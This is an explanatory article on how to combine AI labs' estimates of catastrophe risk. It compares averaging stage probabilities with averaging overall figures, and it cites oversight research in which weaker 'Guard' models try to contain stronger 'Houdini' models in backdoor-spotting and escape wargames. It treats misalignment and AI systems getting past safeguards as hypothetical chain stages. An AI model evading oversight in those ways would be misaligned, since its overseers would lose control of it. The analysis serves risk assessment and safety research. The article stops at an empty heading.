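# Pooling stage-by-stage probabilities or overall estimates of AI catastrophe

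## The two ways of combining the estimates

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, sometimes plan a step that nobody could reverse if it went wrong, such as training a system far stronger than any before it or putting a system in charge of building its own successor. Whether the step is safe enough depends partly on how likely it is to end in catastrophe, and the companies best placed to estimate that probability may disagree widely. A regulator, a joint committee or the companies themselves then have to combine the estimates into one number and compare it with the highest risk they are willing to accept.

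There are two natural ways to combine the companies' estimates. Each company can state a probability for the whole catastrophe, and the decision-maker averages those. Or each company can estimate the separate events that would have to happen along the way, and the decision-maker averages the estimates for each event and multiplies the averages together. The two methods can give answers that differ several-fold from the same opinions, which is enough to turn a refusal into an approval. Because both look like routine arithmetic, a committee could easily pick one without noticing that it had made a choice.

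A *lab*, from here on, is a company that develops frontier AI and supplies a risk estimate.

### Probability, odds and averages

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming another has happened, and P(B | A) means the probability of B given A. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four.

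The *chain rule* gives the probability that several events all happen. It multiplies the probability of the first event by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. The rule holds whether or not the events influence one another, as long as every factor after the first is conditional on all the earlier events happening.

Statisticians have several rules for combining different people's probabilities for the same event. The *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic average, with equal weights here unless stated otherwise. The *median* is the middle value when the estimates are sorted. The *geometric mean of odds* averages the logarithms of each person's odds and converts the result back to a probability. These rules can give quite different results. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the linear pool gives 25.5%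 and the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%.

No theory shows which rule is right. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research on merging expert forecasts and finds no agreed best method. It traces the equal-weight average to Francis Galton's work of 1907 and the general weighted version to a 1961 paper by Stone. Even when every forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, the linear pool, which averages their forecasts, is spread too widely and is not well calibrated. Roger Cooke's more elaborate scheme gives more weight to experts whose earlier forecasts matched what happened, but in the work the review cites, advanced methods improved only marginally on equal weights. Cooke's scheme would also be hard to apply here because no lab has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes.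 With no basis for weighting the labs differently, equal weights are the default.

### The three-stage chain

A *stage* is one of the events that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur. A simple version has three:

- D, dangerous capability: the planned step produces a system able to cause a catastrophe.
- M, misalignment: that system pursues aims its developers did not intend, in a way that would lead to catastrophe if nothing stopped it.
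- F, failed safeguards: monitoring, access limits and other protections do not stop it.

Other authors cut the path more finely, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did with the six premises of his argument about power-seeking AI. With three stages, the chain rule reads

P(catastrophe) = P(D) × P(M | D) × P(F | D and M).

A *stage estimate* is a lab's probability for one stage, given that all the earlier stages have happened. A *bottom-line estimate* is its probability for the whole catastrophe. If a lab's estimates are consistent, its bottom-line estimate equals the product of its stage estimates. The example below assumes this, though real forecasters' estimates are not always consistent.

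Call lab A's three stage estimates a₁, a₂ and a₃, and likewise for labs B and C. *Bottom-line pooling* multiplies within each lab and then averages across the labs:

(a₁a₂a₃ + b₁b₂b₃ + c₁c₂c₃) / 3.

*Stage pooling* averages across the labs at each stage and then multiplies:

(a₁ + b₁ + c₁)/3 × (a₂ + b₂ + c₂)/3 × (a₃ + b₃ + c₃)/3.

The ingredients are the same nine numbers. Only the order of the two operations changes.

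Here are nine invented numbers for three invented labs. Lab A is worried, lab C is relaxed, and lab B sits between them.

| | Dangerous capability | Misalignment | Failed safeguards | Whole catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18% |
| Lab B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Lab C | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03% |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.173 | 6.4% |

Bottom-line pooling averages the last column and gives 6.4%. Stage pooling multiplies the three averages in the bottom row (0.6 × 0.25 × 0.173) and gives 2.6%. The bottom-line figure is about two and a half times as large because the lab that gives the highest probability at one stage also gives the highest at the other two.

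Suppose the labs had agreed in advance to go ahead only if the pooled risk was below 5%. They would go ahead under stage pooling, which gives 2.6%, but not under bottom-line pooling, which gives 6.4%, even though the labs' views and the evidence are the same in both cases. The two methods would lead to different decisions for any limit between those figures.

The 6.4% also depends heavily on one participant. Lab A's estimate of 18% contributes 6 of the 6.4 percentage points and lab B's contributes 0.4, while lab C's is too small to affect the rounded result. Two of the three labs would go ahead based on their own estimates. Whether lab A should have this much influence depends on why the labs disagree, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

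Lab C's estimate of 0.02 for failed safeguards applies only if a dangerous and misaligned system already exists. Lab C gives that situation a probability of 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%. It therefore has to judge how its safeguards would perform in a situation it does not expect, and stage pooling gives that judgment the same weight as lab A's, even though lab A thinks the situation is 45% likely.

The averaging rule is a separate choice from the method, and it matters at least as much. With medians, both methods give 1.2%, because lab B's estimate is the middle one at every stage. With the geometric mean of odds, bottom-line pooling gives 0.9% and stage pooling gives 1.3%, so the order is reversed and both are well below the 5% limit. The gap between 6.4% and 2.6% comes from using the linear pool, the rule most people use when asked to take an average.

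### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a prominent advocate of the idea that labs should supply numbers of this kind. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for safe AI development. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), he and three students named the probability that powerful AI escapes human control the *Compton constant*, after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Compton and his colleagues are supposed to have estimated the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, found it tiny, and supported the test.

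The precedent is less well established than its use as a model suggests. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and put the estimate at under 3 in 100,000. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) cites a 1959 interview with Compton in which the figure was slightly less than one in three million, about a hundred times smaller.

Tegmark told The Guardian that companies "have to calculate the percentage" and that feeling good about their systems was not enough. He thought a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations* describes him as wanting a standardised approach across companies. Neither account includes a rule for combining several companies' percentages into the agreed figure. Bottom-line pooling and stage pooling would each provide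 such a rule. If the companies published their percentages and a newspaper averaged them, that would be bottom-line pooling by default.

Tegmark's own figure was 90%. The 2025 paper suggests how one might calculate such a number. Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games in which a weaker "Guard" tries to keep control of, or see through, a stronger "Houdini". They fitted curves relating skill at each game to general ability, then used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's on the Elo scale used in chess. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for a debate game (where a judge choosing at random is right half the time), 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame about an AI trying to escape. The last two imply failure about nine times in ten, close to Tegmark's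 figure. But Engels and colleagues describe the games as simplified, and they want results from more realistic settings before treating the output as an estimate of the Compton constant.

Their model also multiplies probabilities, but the product is the probability of safety, whereas in the three-stage chain it is the risk itself. Oversight proceeds in steps, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, and it works only if every step works. The risk is therefore one minus the product. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that compound or reduce the errors.

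Another of their calculations shows how much the gap between 6.4% and 2.6% matters. If labs repeatedly take a step with the same risk, and any single failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control shrinks by the same factor each time. It falls to one half after about 26 steps at 2.6% per step, and after between ten and eleven steps at 6.4%. Either risk would look extraordinarily high in the industries that Engels and colleagues use for comparison, where US limits are below one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft fatality rates and below one in 10,000 per year for reactor core damage. The 5% limit in the example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a proposal.

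### What labs publish about their own risk

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave its overall verdicts on misalignment in words rather than numbers in the documents it published during 2026. The company issues a *system card* with each new model, describing its abilities and safeguards, and a less frequent *risk report* covering all its models. Early in the year, Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, also rates overall alignment risk as "very low". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quoted a fuller wording, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

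In August Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. Anthropic gave the same reason in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, where it said it was less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". So the different ratings for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 seem to reflect a change in the company's confidence more than a difference between the models.

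A decision-maker cannot average "low" with another lab's "very low", or tell whether the August change meant the risk was 1.5 times or ten times as large. The word also describes a different event from the catastrophe itself, because Anthropic defines the relevant threat as misaligned actions that irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Estimates of different events should not be averaged together by either method.

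Executives have been more willing to give numbers. Engels and colleagues, citing a 2023 interview with *Fortune*, attribute to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an estimate of roughly 10–20% that people lose control of superintelligent AI. They place his view between those of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom they list among those who think loss of control is the default outcome, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is negligible. Amodei's figure is a kind of overall estimate. It is his personal view of where the whole technology is heading, so it does not conflict with his company's "low" estimate for the models it has already built.

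Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closest to giving a set of stage estimates. Its main claims largely follow the three-stage chain. It describes the models as "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. According to the report, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from that hidden misalignment, and "likely" to mitigate harm from known misalignment or from unknown misalignment that shows only in some contexts.

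Turning this into stage estimates would take some work even if every phrase had a number attached. Some of the claims concern expected harm, which combines an outcome's probability with its severity. Others are separate lines of evidence for a single stage. For example, four claims about hidden misalignment have ratings between "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely", and together they support the stronger verdict of "very unlikely". Multiplying those four as if they were stages would give a meaningless number.

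Outsiders have started to check such arguments. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. A review like this gives a second opinion on one lab's evidence, but pooling requires several labs' estimates of the same event.

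No such set of numerical stage estimates from rival labs appears to be public, although another company's safety documents could contain one. Labs A, B and C are therefore hypothetical.

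## Why averaging first and multiplying first give different numbers

The gap between 6.4% and 2.6% in the three-lab example exists because the same lab is the most worried at every stage. When people with higher estimates at one stage also have higher estimates at the others, the average of their products is larger than the product of their averages. For two stages, the exact difference follows from a few lines of algebra.

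### Two stages

Suppose there are two stages and any number of labs. Lab i gives the first stage a probability pᵢ, and gives the second stage a probability qᵢ if the first has happened. Let p̄ and q̄ be the averages across the labs, and let dᵢ and eᵢ be the amounts by which lab i differs from those averages. Lab i's bottom-line estimate is then

pᵢqᵢ = (p̄ + dᵢ)(q̄ + eᵢ) = p̄q̄ + p̄eᵢ + q̄dᵢ + dᵢeᵢ.

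Now average both sides over the labs. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the two middle terms disappear:

average of pᵢqᵢ = p̄q̄ + average of dᵢeᵢ.

Bottom-line pooling gives the left-hand side, and stage pooling gives p̄q̄. The remaining term is the *covariance* of the labs' estimates for the two stages. It is positive when labs with above-average estimates for one stage tend to have above-average estimates for the other, and negative when they tend to have below-average ones.

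In the example, the estimates for dangerous capability differ from their average of 0.6 by +0.3, 0 and −0.3. The estimates for misalignment differ from their average of 0.25 by +0.25, −0.05 and −0.2. Multiplying each lab's two deviations gives 0.075, 0 and 0.06, which average 0.045. For these two stages, averaging first therefore gives 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and multiplying first gives 0.15 + 0.045 = 0.195.

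If all the labs agree on one of the two stages, the covariance is zero however much they disagree on the other. A large gap between the two results therefore requires wide disagreement on both stages, relative to the average estimate for each. A panel split between 1% and 20% contributes more to the ratio of the two results than one split between 50% and 90%, even though the second pair of numbers is further apart.

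The covariance describes how the labs differ from one another, not whether the two events depend on each other. It can be large even if every lab believes that the events are independent.

Nuclear safety engineers call the same gap the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. It arises in probabilistic risk assessment, the standard calculation of how a plant might fail, which multiplies many failure probabilities that nobody knows exactly. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a system with two similar valves that fails only if neither opens. The engineer is unsure how often such valves fail but uses the same records for both, so if one valve's failure rate is high, the other's is too. The average estimate of a valve's failure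 probability is 0.0015. Squaring it gives 2.3 in a million for a double failure, but averaging the squares gives 6.0 in a million, about 2.7 times as large. The algebra is the same when the range of values comes from different labs' opinions instead of one engineer's uncertainty.

For computer simulations, Drouin and colleagues recommend drawing one failure probability on each run and using it for both valves. The equivalent for a panel of labs is to pick one lab at random on each run and use all of its stage estimates, which amounts to bottom-line pooling. Drouin and colleagues add that the error is particularly large when more than two such components must fail together or when the uncertainty is wide.

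The parallel is imperfect. The engineer has good reason to think that one failure rate applies to both valves, but a committee can't assume that a lab which is right about misalignment is also right about safeguards.

### More than two stages

The same identity covers a third stage if we treat the first two as one. The labs' probabilities for dangerous capability and misalignment together are 0.45, 0.12 and 0.015, which average 0.195. Their estimates for failed safeguards are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.02, which average 0.173. The covariance between the two sets is 0.0303, so bottom-line pooling gives 0.195 × 0.173 + 0.0303, or 6.4%. About four fifths of the gap arises at this last step, where Labs A and C differ by a factor of 30 on the combined first two stages and by a factor of 20 on failed safeguards.

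Under the linear pool, stage pooling never gives the higher number if the labs rank in the same order at every stage. With two stages, (pⱼ − pₖ)(qⱼ − qₖ) cannot be negative for any two labs j and k, because the lab with the higher p also has the higher q. Summing over every pair of labs and rearranging shows that the average of the products is at least the product of the averages, which is *Chebyshev's sum inequality*. The labs' products are also in the same order, so the argument can be repeated for each further stage.

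Identical rankings are enough to make bottom-line pooling give the higher figure, but they aren't necessary. If labs A and B swapped their estimates for failed safeguards, bottom-line pooling would give 3.1%, still above the 2.6% from stage pooling. If labs A and C swapped theirs instead, bottom-line pooling would give the lower figure. The three bottom-line estimates would be 0.9%, 1.2% and 0.6%, which average 0.9%. Stage pooling would still give 2.6%, more than twice the highest estimate from any lab.

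Stage pooling gives 2.6% after every such swap because the average at each stage doesn't depend on which lab gave which number. There are 216 ways to distribute the nine estimates among the labs while keeping each at its own stage. The average of the 216 bottom-line results is exactly 2.6%, and none is larger than the 6.4% from the original arrangement, in which lab A has the highest number at every stage.

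With n labs and k stages, bottom-line pooling can give at most n to the power k − 1 times the probability that stage pooling gives, which is nine times for three labs and three stages. The ratio is close to nine if one lab thinks every stage is nearly certain and the other two think every stage is nearly impossible. Bottom-line pooling then gives about 33% and stage pooling about 4%. The ratio has no lower limit above zero, because each lab might rule out a different stage. Bottom-line pooling would then give zero, while stage pooling would still give a positive probability.

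The result of stage pooling also depends on how many stages the questionnaire has. If the labs estimate misalignment and failed safeguards as a single stage, their probabilities for it are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.001, and stage pooling gives 4.4% instead of 2.6%, although no lab has changed its views. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) discusses the requirement that a group's probability for an event should depend only on its members' probabilities for that event. Stage pooling fails this requirement for the catastrophe, while bottom-line pooling meets it. One reason the paper gives for the requirement is that it stops whoever sets the agenda from changing a result by adding or removing other events.

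The requirement has critics, and Dietrich and List themselves find it less compelling for artificial combinations of events. They think it is implausible to work out a group's probability for "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" while ignoring what its members think about blizzards and about interest rates. A catastrophe made up of three events is also a combination, but its parts are much more closely related than blizzards and interest rates. The objection therefore has some force against bottom-line pooling, but less than in their example.

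### Weights that make the two methods agree

The linear pool can give the same answer stage by stage, provided that the labs' weights change along the way. A conditional probability is the probability of both events divided by the probability of the first. With equal weights at the start, the linear pool's probability of misalignment given dangerous capability is therefore

(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃).

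This is a weighted average of the three misalignment estimates, in which each lab's weight is proportional to the probability it gave to dangerous capability. At the safeguards stage, each lab's weight is proportional to the probability it gave to dangerous capability and misalignment together. In the example the weights shift quickly:

| | Dangerous capability | Misalignment | Failed safeguards |
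|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of lab A | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Weight of lab B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Weight of lab C | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Pooled stage estimate | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.329 |

Multiplying the bottom row gives 0.6 × 0.325 × 0.329 = 6.4%, the same as bottom-line pooling.

A committee that starts by thinking each lab equally likely to be right, and then learns that the earlier stages have happened, would get these same weights from Bayes' theorem. Lab C gave a dangerous and misaligned system a probability of only 1.5%. If such a system appeared, the committee would have good reason to trust lab C less, but stage pooling with equal weights does not account for this.

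The difference would matter in practice if the labs took the planned step gradually. Suppose testing shows that the new system is dangerously capable, but nobody yet knows whether it is misaligned. The probability of catastrophe then rises to 10.7% with the updated weights, which is above the illustrative limit of 5%, but only to 4.3% with equal weights.

A reasonable objection to the updated weights is that they reflect how likely each lab thought the situation was, not how much it knows about safeguards. Lab C might have the best safeguards team in the industry and still get only 3% of the weight on the question its staff understand best. A committee could correct for this by starting with unequal weights, but it would then need some way to judge the labs' expertise.

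The linear pool can also make two events dependent when every lab considers them independent. Suppose that every lab thought misalignment equally likely whether or not the system was dangerously capable. The pooled probability of misalignment would be 0.25 overall but 0.325 given dangerous capability. Dietrich and List include this failure to preserve a unanimous judgement among the known objections to their requirement. This is the covariance term again, because the dependence comes only from the disagreement between the labs.

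### One lab right throughout, or a different lab at each stage

Each method fits a different assumption about how the labs might be right. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which common pooling rules give the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. The alternatives might be experts, models or readings of a text, and each is weighted by the probability that it applies.

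In bottom-line pooling, one lab is right about every stage, and each of the three labs has a one-third chance of being that lab. In stage pooling, the lab that is right is drawn independently at each stage, so lab A might be right about capability, lab C about misalignment and lab B about safeguards. That gives 27 equally likely combinations of labs. The three combinations that keep the same lab throughout have an average probability of catastrophe of 6.4%, the other 24 average 2.1%, and all 27 together average 2.6%.

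James Titus and Vijay Narayanan faced a version of this choice in the 1990s, when they estimated the probability of different amounts of sea level rise for the US Environmental Protection Agency. *The Risk of Sea Level Rise* describes their calculation, which had 35 uncertain parameters. Twenty researchers supplied probabilities for the parameters they had studied. Titus and Narayanan decided to take all the climate parameters in each run of their simulation from one climate reviewer and all the Antarctic parameters from one Antarctic reviewer, rather than pool the opinions on each parameter separately.

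They did this to preserve what they called the reviewers' "consistent visions". For example, reviewers who expected less deep water to rise in the oceans generally also expected less warming in Greenland, but only one of them had stated the connection. Pooling the parameters one at a time would have lost that connection. Between fields, however, they combined reviewers freely, pairing any climate reviewer with any Antarctic one, which allowed about two hundred combinations. They had little choice, because almost nobody had given an opinion on everything.

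When each lab estimates all three stages, a committee can multiply each lab's own estimates together before averaging across labs. The case for averaging each stage first would have to rest on a belief that the labs' errors at different stages are unrelated, which seems doubtful for a panel like the one in the example. If the labs' rankings at the three stages were unrelated, three labs would have only a 1 in 36 chance of falling in the same order at every stage. A consistent order suggests that something general, such as a lab's overall view of how hard AI is to control, affects all its estimates, though it doesn't show that any of the labs is right.

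The committee could also divide its confidence between the two pictures, giving probability λ to one lab being right throughout and 1 − λ to a separate draw at each stage. The pooled risk is then 6.4% × λ + 2.6% × (1 − λ), which passes 5% when λ reaches about 0.63. Tammet and colleagues describe a similar mixture for two lines of reasoning that partly overlap, and there too someone has to estimate how much they overlap.

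Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University who reviewed the sea level study, objected to pooling the reviewers' opinions at all. She argued that with equal weights, the result depends too much on who is on the panel. She wanted the researchers, Titus and Narayanan, either to choose the probabilities themselves or to report each reviewer's results separately. They accepted that their results were sensitive to the panel, but replied that without a combined figure, the study's users would have to do the averaging themselves and would probably do it badly. Her objection also applies to pooling labs' estimates. Adding a fourth lab with the same estimates as lab C would lower the bottom-line result from 6.4% to 4.8%, below the limit, without adding new evidence.

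### Medians and geometric means

With medians instead of arithmetic means, the two methods agree if an odd number of labs rank in the same order at every stage, because the same lab is then in the middle each time. Otherwise, stage pooling can give a higher or lower number than the median bottom-line estimate. Suppose one lab estimates 0.9 and 0.2 for two stages and another estimates 0.2 and 0.9, so both have a bottom-line estimate of 18%. If a third lab estimates 0.2 at both stages, the median bottom-line estimate is 18% and stage pooling gives 4%. If the third lab instead estimates 0.9 at both stages, the median bottom-line estimate is still 18% but stage pooling gives 81%.

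The geometric mean of probabilities gives the same result whether you average or multiply first. For three labs, it is the cube root of the product of their estimates, and the order of multiplication doesn't change that product. In the example, the geometric means for the three stages are 0.545, 0.171 and 0.093. Their product is 0.87%, which is also the geometric mean of the three overall estimates.

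These geometric means do not behave like probabilities. The geometric mean of the labs' probabilities for dangerous capability is 0.545, and that of their probabilities against it is 0.304. The two add up to 0.849, but they should add up to 1 because the system must either have the capability or lack it. The usual fix is to divide both by their sum, which gives 0.642 and 0.358. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, also known as the *logarithmic pool*, gives exactly the same probabilities.

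The logarithmic pool is close to the linear pool when the estimates are moderate. For estimates of 0.3 and 0.8, Tammet and colleagues give 0.55 for the linear pool and 0.57 for the logarithmic pool. The two differ much more when one estimate is very small. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives about 0.03 for the logarithmic pool of 0.001 and 0.5, whereas their arithmetic average is about 0.25.

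### Why pooling odds reverses the gap

Dividing by the sum is harmless for a single event, but with several stages it makes the two orders give different numbers, because stage pooling divides at every stage and bottom-line pooling divides only once.

| | Geometric mean | Normalising sum | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | 0.545 | 0.849 | 0.642 |
| Misalignment | 0.171 | 0.895 | 0.191 |
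| Failed safeguards | 0.093 | 0.902 | 0.103 |
| Product of the three stages | 0.0087 | 0.685 | 1.3% |
| Whole catastrophe | 0.0087 | 0.941 | 0.9% |

Both methods start from the same 0.0087. Stage pooling divides it by 0.685 and bottom-line pooling by 0.941, so stage pooling gives the higher number. The normalising sum is 1 when the labs agree completely and falls as they disagree. *Information from coincidences* (2026) gives a precise version of this, in which minus the logarithm of the sum equals the smallest possible average distance between the labs' probabilities and any single compromise, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, the labs differ a good deal about each stage, but they all think a catastrophe will probably not happen, so the sum for the catastrophe is close to 1.

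The reversal holds in general when pooling with the geometric mean of odds, because pooling stage by stage then never gives a lower number than pooling overall estimates, however the labs rank. The proof below is an original derivation, not a published theorem, but it needs only the standard fact that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers.

Write G(x) for the geometric mean of the labs' values of x. For any event with probability p, the normalising sum is G(p) + G(1 − p). It is at most 1, because the corresponding arithmetic means add up to exactly 1. It follows that geometric means are *superadditive*:

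G(x) + G(y) ≤ G(x + y).

Dividing both sides by G(x + y) shows why. The left side becomes the geometric mean of x/(x + y) plus the geometric mean of y/(x + y). These two fractions add up to 1 for every lab, so their geometric means add up to at most 1.

Now take two stages with probabilities p and q, and call their normalising sums S₁ and S₂. Then

S₁S₂ = G(p)S₂ + G(1 − p)S₂

≤ G(p)S₂ + G(1 − p)

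= G(pq) + G(p(1 − q)) + G(1 − p)

≤ G(pq) + G(1 − pq).

The first inequality holds because S₂ is at most 1. The second uses superadditivity, since p(1 − q) and 1 − p add up to 1 − pq. The last line is the normalising sum for the probability that both stages happen. Stage pooling divides the same geometric mean by a number no larger than this sum, so its result cannot be lower than that of pooling the overall estimates. The argument extends to more stages by treating the first two as one and repeating the steps.

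The proof also works with unequal weights, as long as each lab keeps the same weight at every stage. With a small change, it covers weights that add up to more than 1. Forecasters sometimes use such weights to push a pooled estimate further from 50%, because each forecaster may know something the others don't. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a weight of 1 for every expert is exactly right if their evidence is independent given the outcome and the calculation allows for their shared starting point, but much smaller weights usually make sense because experts' evidence overlaps. In the three-lab example, doubling the average log-odds gives 0.05% with stage pooling and 0.009% with bottom-line pooling, about a sixfold gap. This doubling would be hard to justify for labs that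 read much of the same research.

The committee can pool odds without choosing between the two orders by applying the geometric rule once to the full list of outcomes: no dangerous capability, a capable system that is not misaligned, a misaligned system that the safeguards stop, and catastrophe. In the example this gives 1.1%. The result always lies between those of stage pooling and bottom-line pooling. For two stages, the sum that the geometric rule divides by is the third line of the proof.

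*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that a logarithmic pool with weights adding up to 1 gives the same result whether the group pools before or after using new information to rule out some outcomes. But it lacks what *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) calls coherent marginalisation, because the pooled probability changes if the group first lumps several outcomes together, as it does when it counts everything short of catastrophe as "no catastrophe". The linear pool has this property, but its result depends on whether the group pools before or after ruling out outcomes. Stage estimates involve both operations, because each one assumes that the earlier stages have happened and lumps together everything that might happen afterwards.

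The choice between the two rules therefore depends on why the labs disagree. Tammet and colleagues find that the logarithmic pool with equal weights is exact when the sources repeat the same evidence, when they have drawn separate samples of equal size, or when they all distort their log-odds by factors that cancel in the averaging. The linear pool is exact when one source is right and the others are not. Labs that share most of their evidence but hold rival theories about what it means fit neither set of conditions neatly. In the example, the logarithmic pool with equal weights gives between 0.9% and 1.3%, which would let the labs go ahead. A committee that chose it would be betting that lab A is not simply right.

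## Dependence between the stages

In discussions of risk estimates, "correlation" can refer to three problems. The stages may depend on each other, for example because a misaligned system is more likely than an aligned one to get past its safeguards. Some labs may be more worried than others in general, so a lab with a high estimate for one stage also has high estimates for the others. Or the labs' errors may share a source, which would make all their estimates too low or all too high.

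The chain rule accounts for dependence between the stages, but it doesn't solve the other two problems. Suppose a lab thinks misalignment makes safeguards more likely to fail. If it estimates the probability that its safeguards fail given a misaligned system, that estimate already includes the dependence, and the product needs no further correction. If it instead estimates how often its safeguards fail in general, the product will be wrong even if that estimate is accurate.

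If some labs give high probabilities at every stage and others give low ones, the estimates for different stages covary across labs. The chain rule can't remove this covariance term, because it applies to one lab's estimates at a time.

Shared errors are harder to spot because labs that make the same mistake will agree with each other. Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested this idea and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts. The paper also describes a preprint by Nogueira and colleagues on code from twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs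 achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed. Labs that hire from the same field and read the same papers may also share errors, and neither way of pooling their estimates would reveal them.

### An unknown fact that affects every stage

A *common factor* is an unknown fact that raises or lowers several stage probabilities together. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. Each of three stages has a probability of 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. The stages are independent once we know which is the case.

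If each of three stages has a probability of 0.9 when alignment is hard and 0.1 when it is easy, and the two cases are equally likely, then each stage has an overall probability of 0.5. Multiplying the three together gives 12.5%. But the probability that all three stages happen is 0.9³, or 72.9%, if alignment is hard and 0.1³, or 0.1%, if it is easy. The average of those two is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

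The chain rule gives 36.5% as well, provided that the forecaster treats each stage that happens as evidence that alignment is hard:

| | Probability that alignment is hard | Probability of the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one stage has happened | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| After two stages have happened | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36.5%. The second and third probabilities are well above the 50% that each stage has unconditionally. A forecaster who raises them too little, to 0.6 and 0.7, ends up with 21%. The multiple-stage fallacy objection depends on whether real forecasters adjust far enough, which is a question for psychology. The error also grows with the number of stages. With six stages, multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 1.6%, but the true figure is 26.6%.

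The same numbers show how a common factor affects pooling. Suppose one lab is sure that alignment is hard and gives 0.9 for every stage, while another is sure that it is easy and gives 0.1. Both think the stages are independent and have applied the chain rule correctly. Bottom-line pooling gives 36.5% and stage pooling gives 12.5%. If both labs were unsure and gave 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 for the three stages, both methods would give 36.5%. Careful conditional estimates therefore account for a common factor in stage pooling when each lab is unsure about it, but not when the labs disagree about it.

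Neither pooling method protects against a mistake that both labs share. If the same misleading experiments convinced both labs that alignment had only a 20% chance of being hard, each lab's overall estimate would be 14.7%, and both methods would produce the same figure.

### Limits on the joint probability

If a committee knows only the unconditional probability of each stage, and not how the stages are related, it can still put limits on the probability that all of them happen.

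The upper limit on the chain's probability is the probability of its least likely stage, since every stage has to happen. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling generative AI, applies this limit to layers of safeguards, where the chance that all the layers fail is no higher than the chance that any given layer fails. The chain's probability equals the limit when the least likely stage happens only in cases where all the others do too.

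The lower limit on the probability that all the stages happen is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that each stage does *not* happen, or zero if that is negative. With stage probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the chances of not happening are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Even if those cases never overlap, they cover only 60% of the possibilities, so the probability that all three stages happen is at least 40%. The upper limit is 70%, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 50.4%.

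When the stages are less likely, the limits are too wide to be very useful. In the common-factor example they are zero and 50%, and both 12.5% and 36.5% fall between them. A committee that will accept at most a 5% risk could not tell from these limits whether the risk is too high.

Narrowing the range takes some information about dependence. For two events with probabilities p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint probability as

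p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the events. For any two stages in the common-factor example ρ is 0.64, which adds 0.16 to the product of 0.25 and gives the correct 0.41. With three or more events, the correlations between pairs are no longer enough to fix the answer.

### The Sally Clark case

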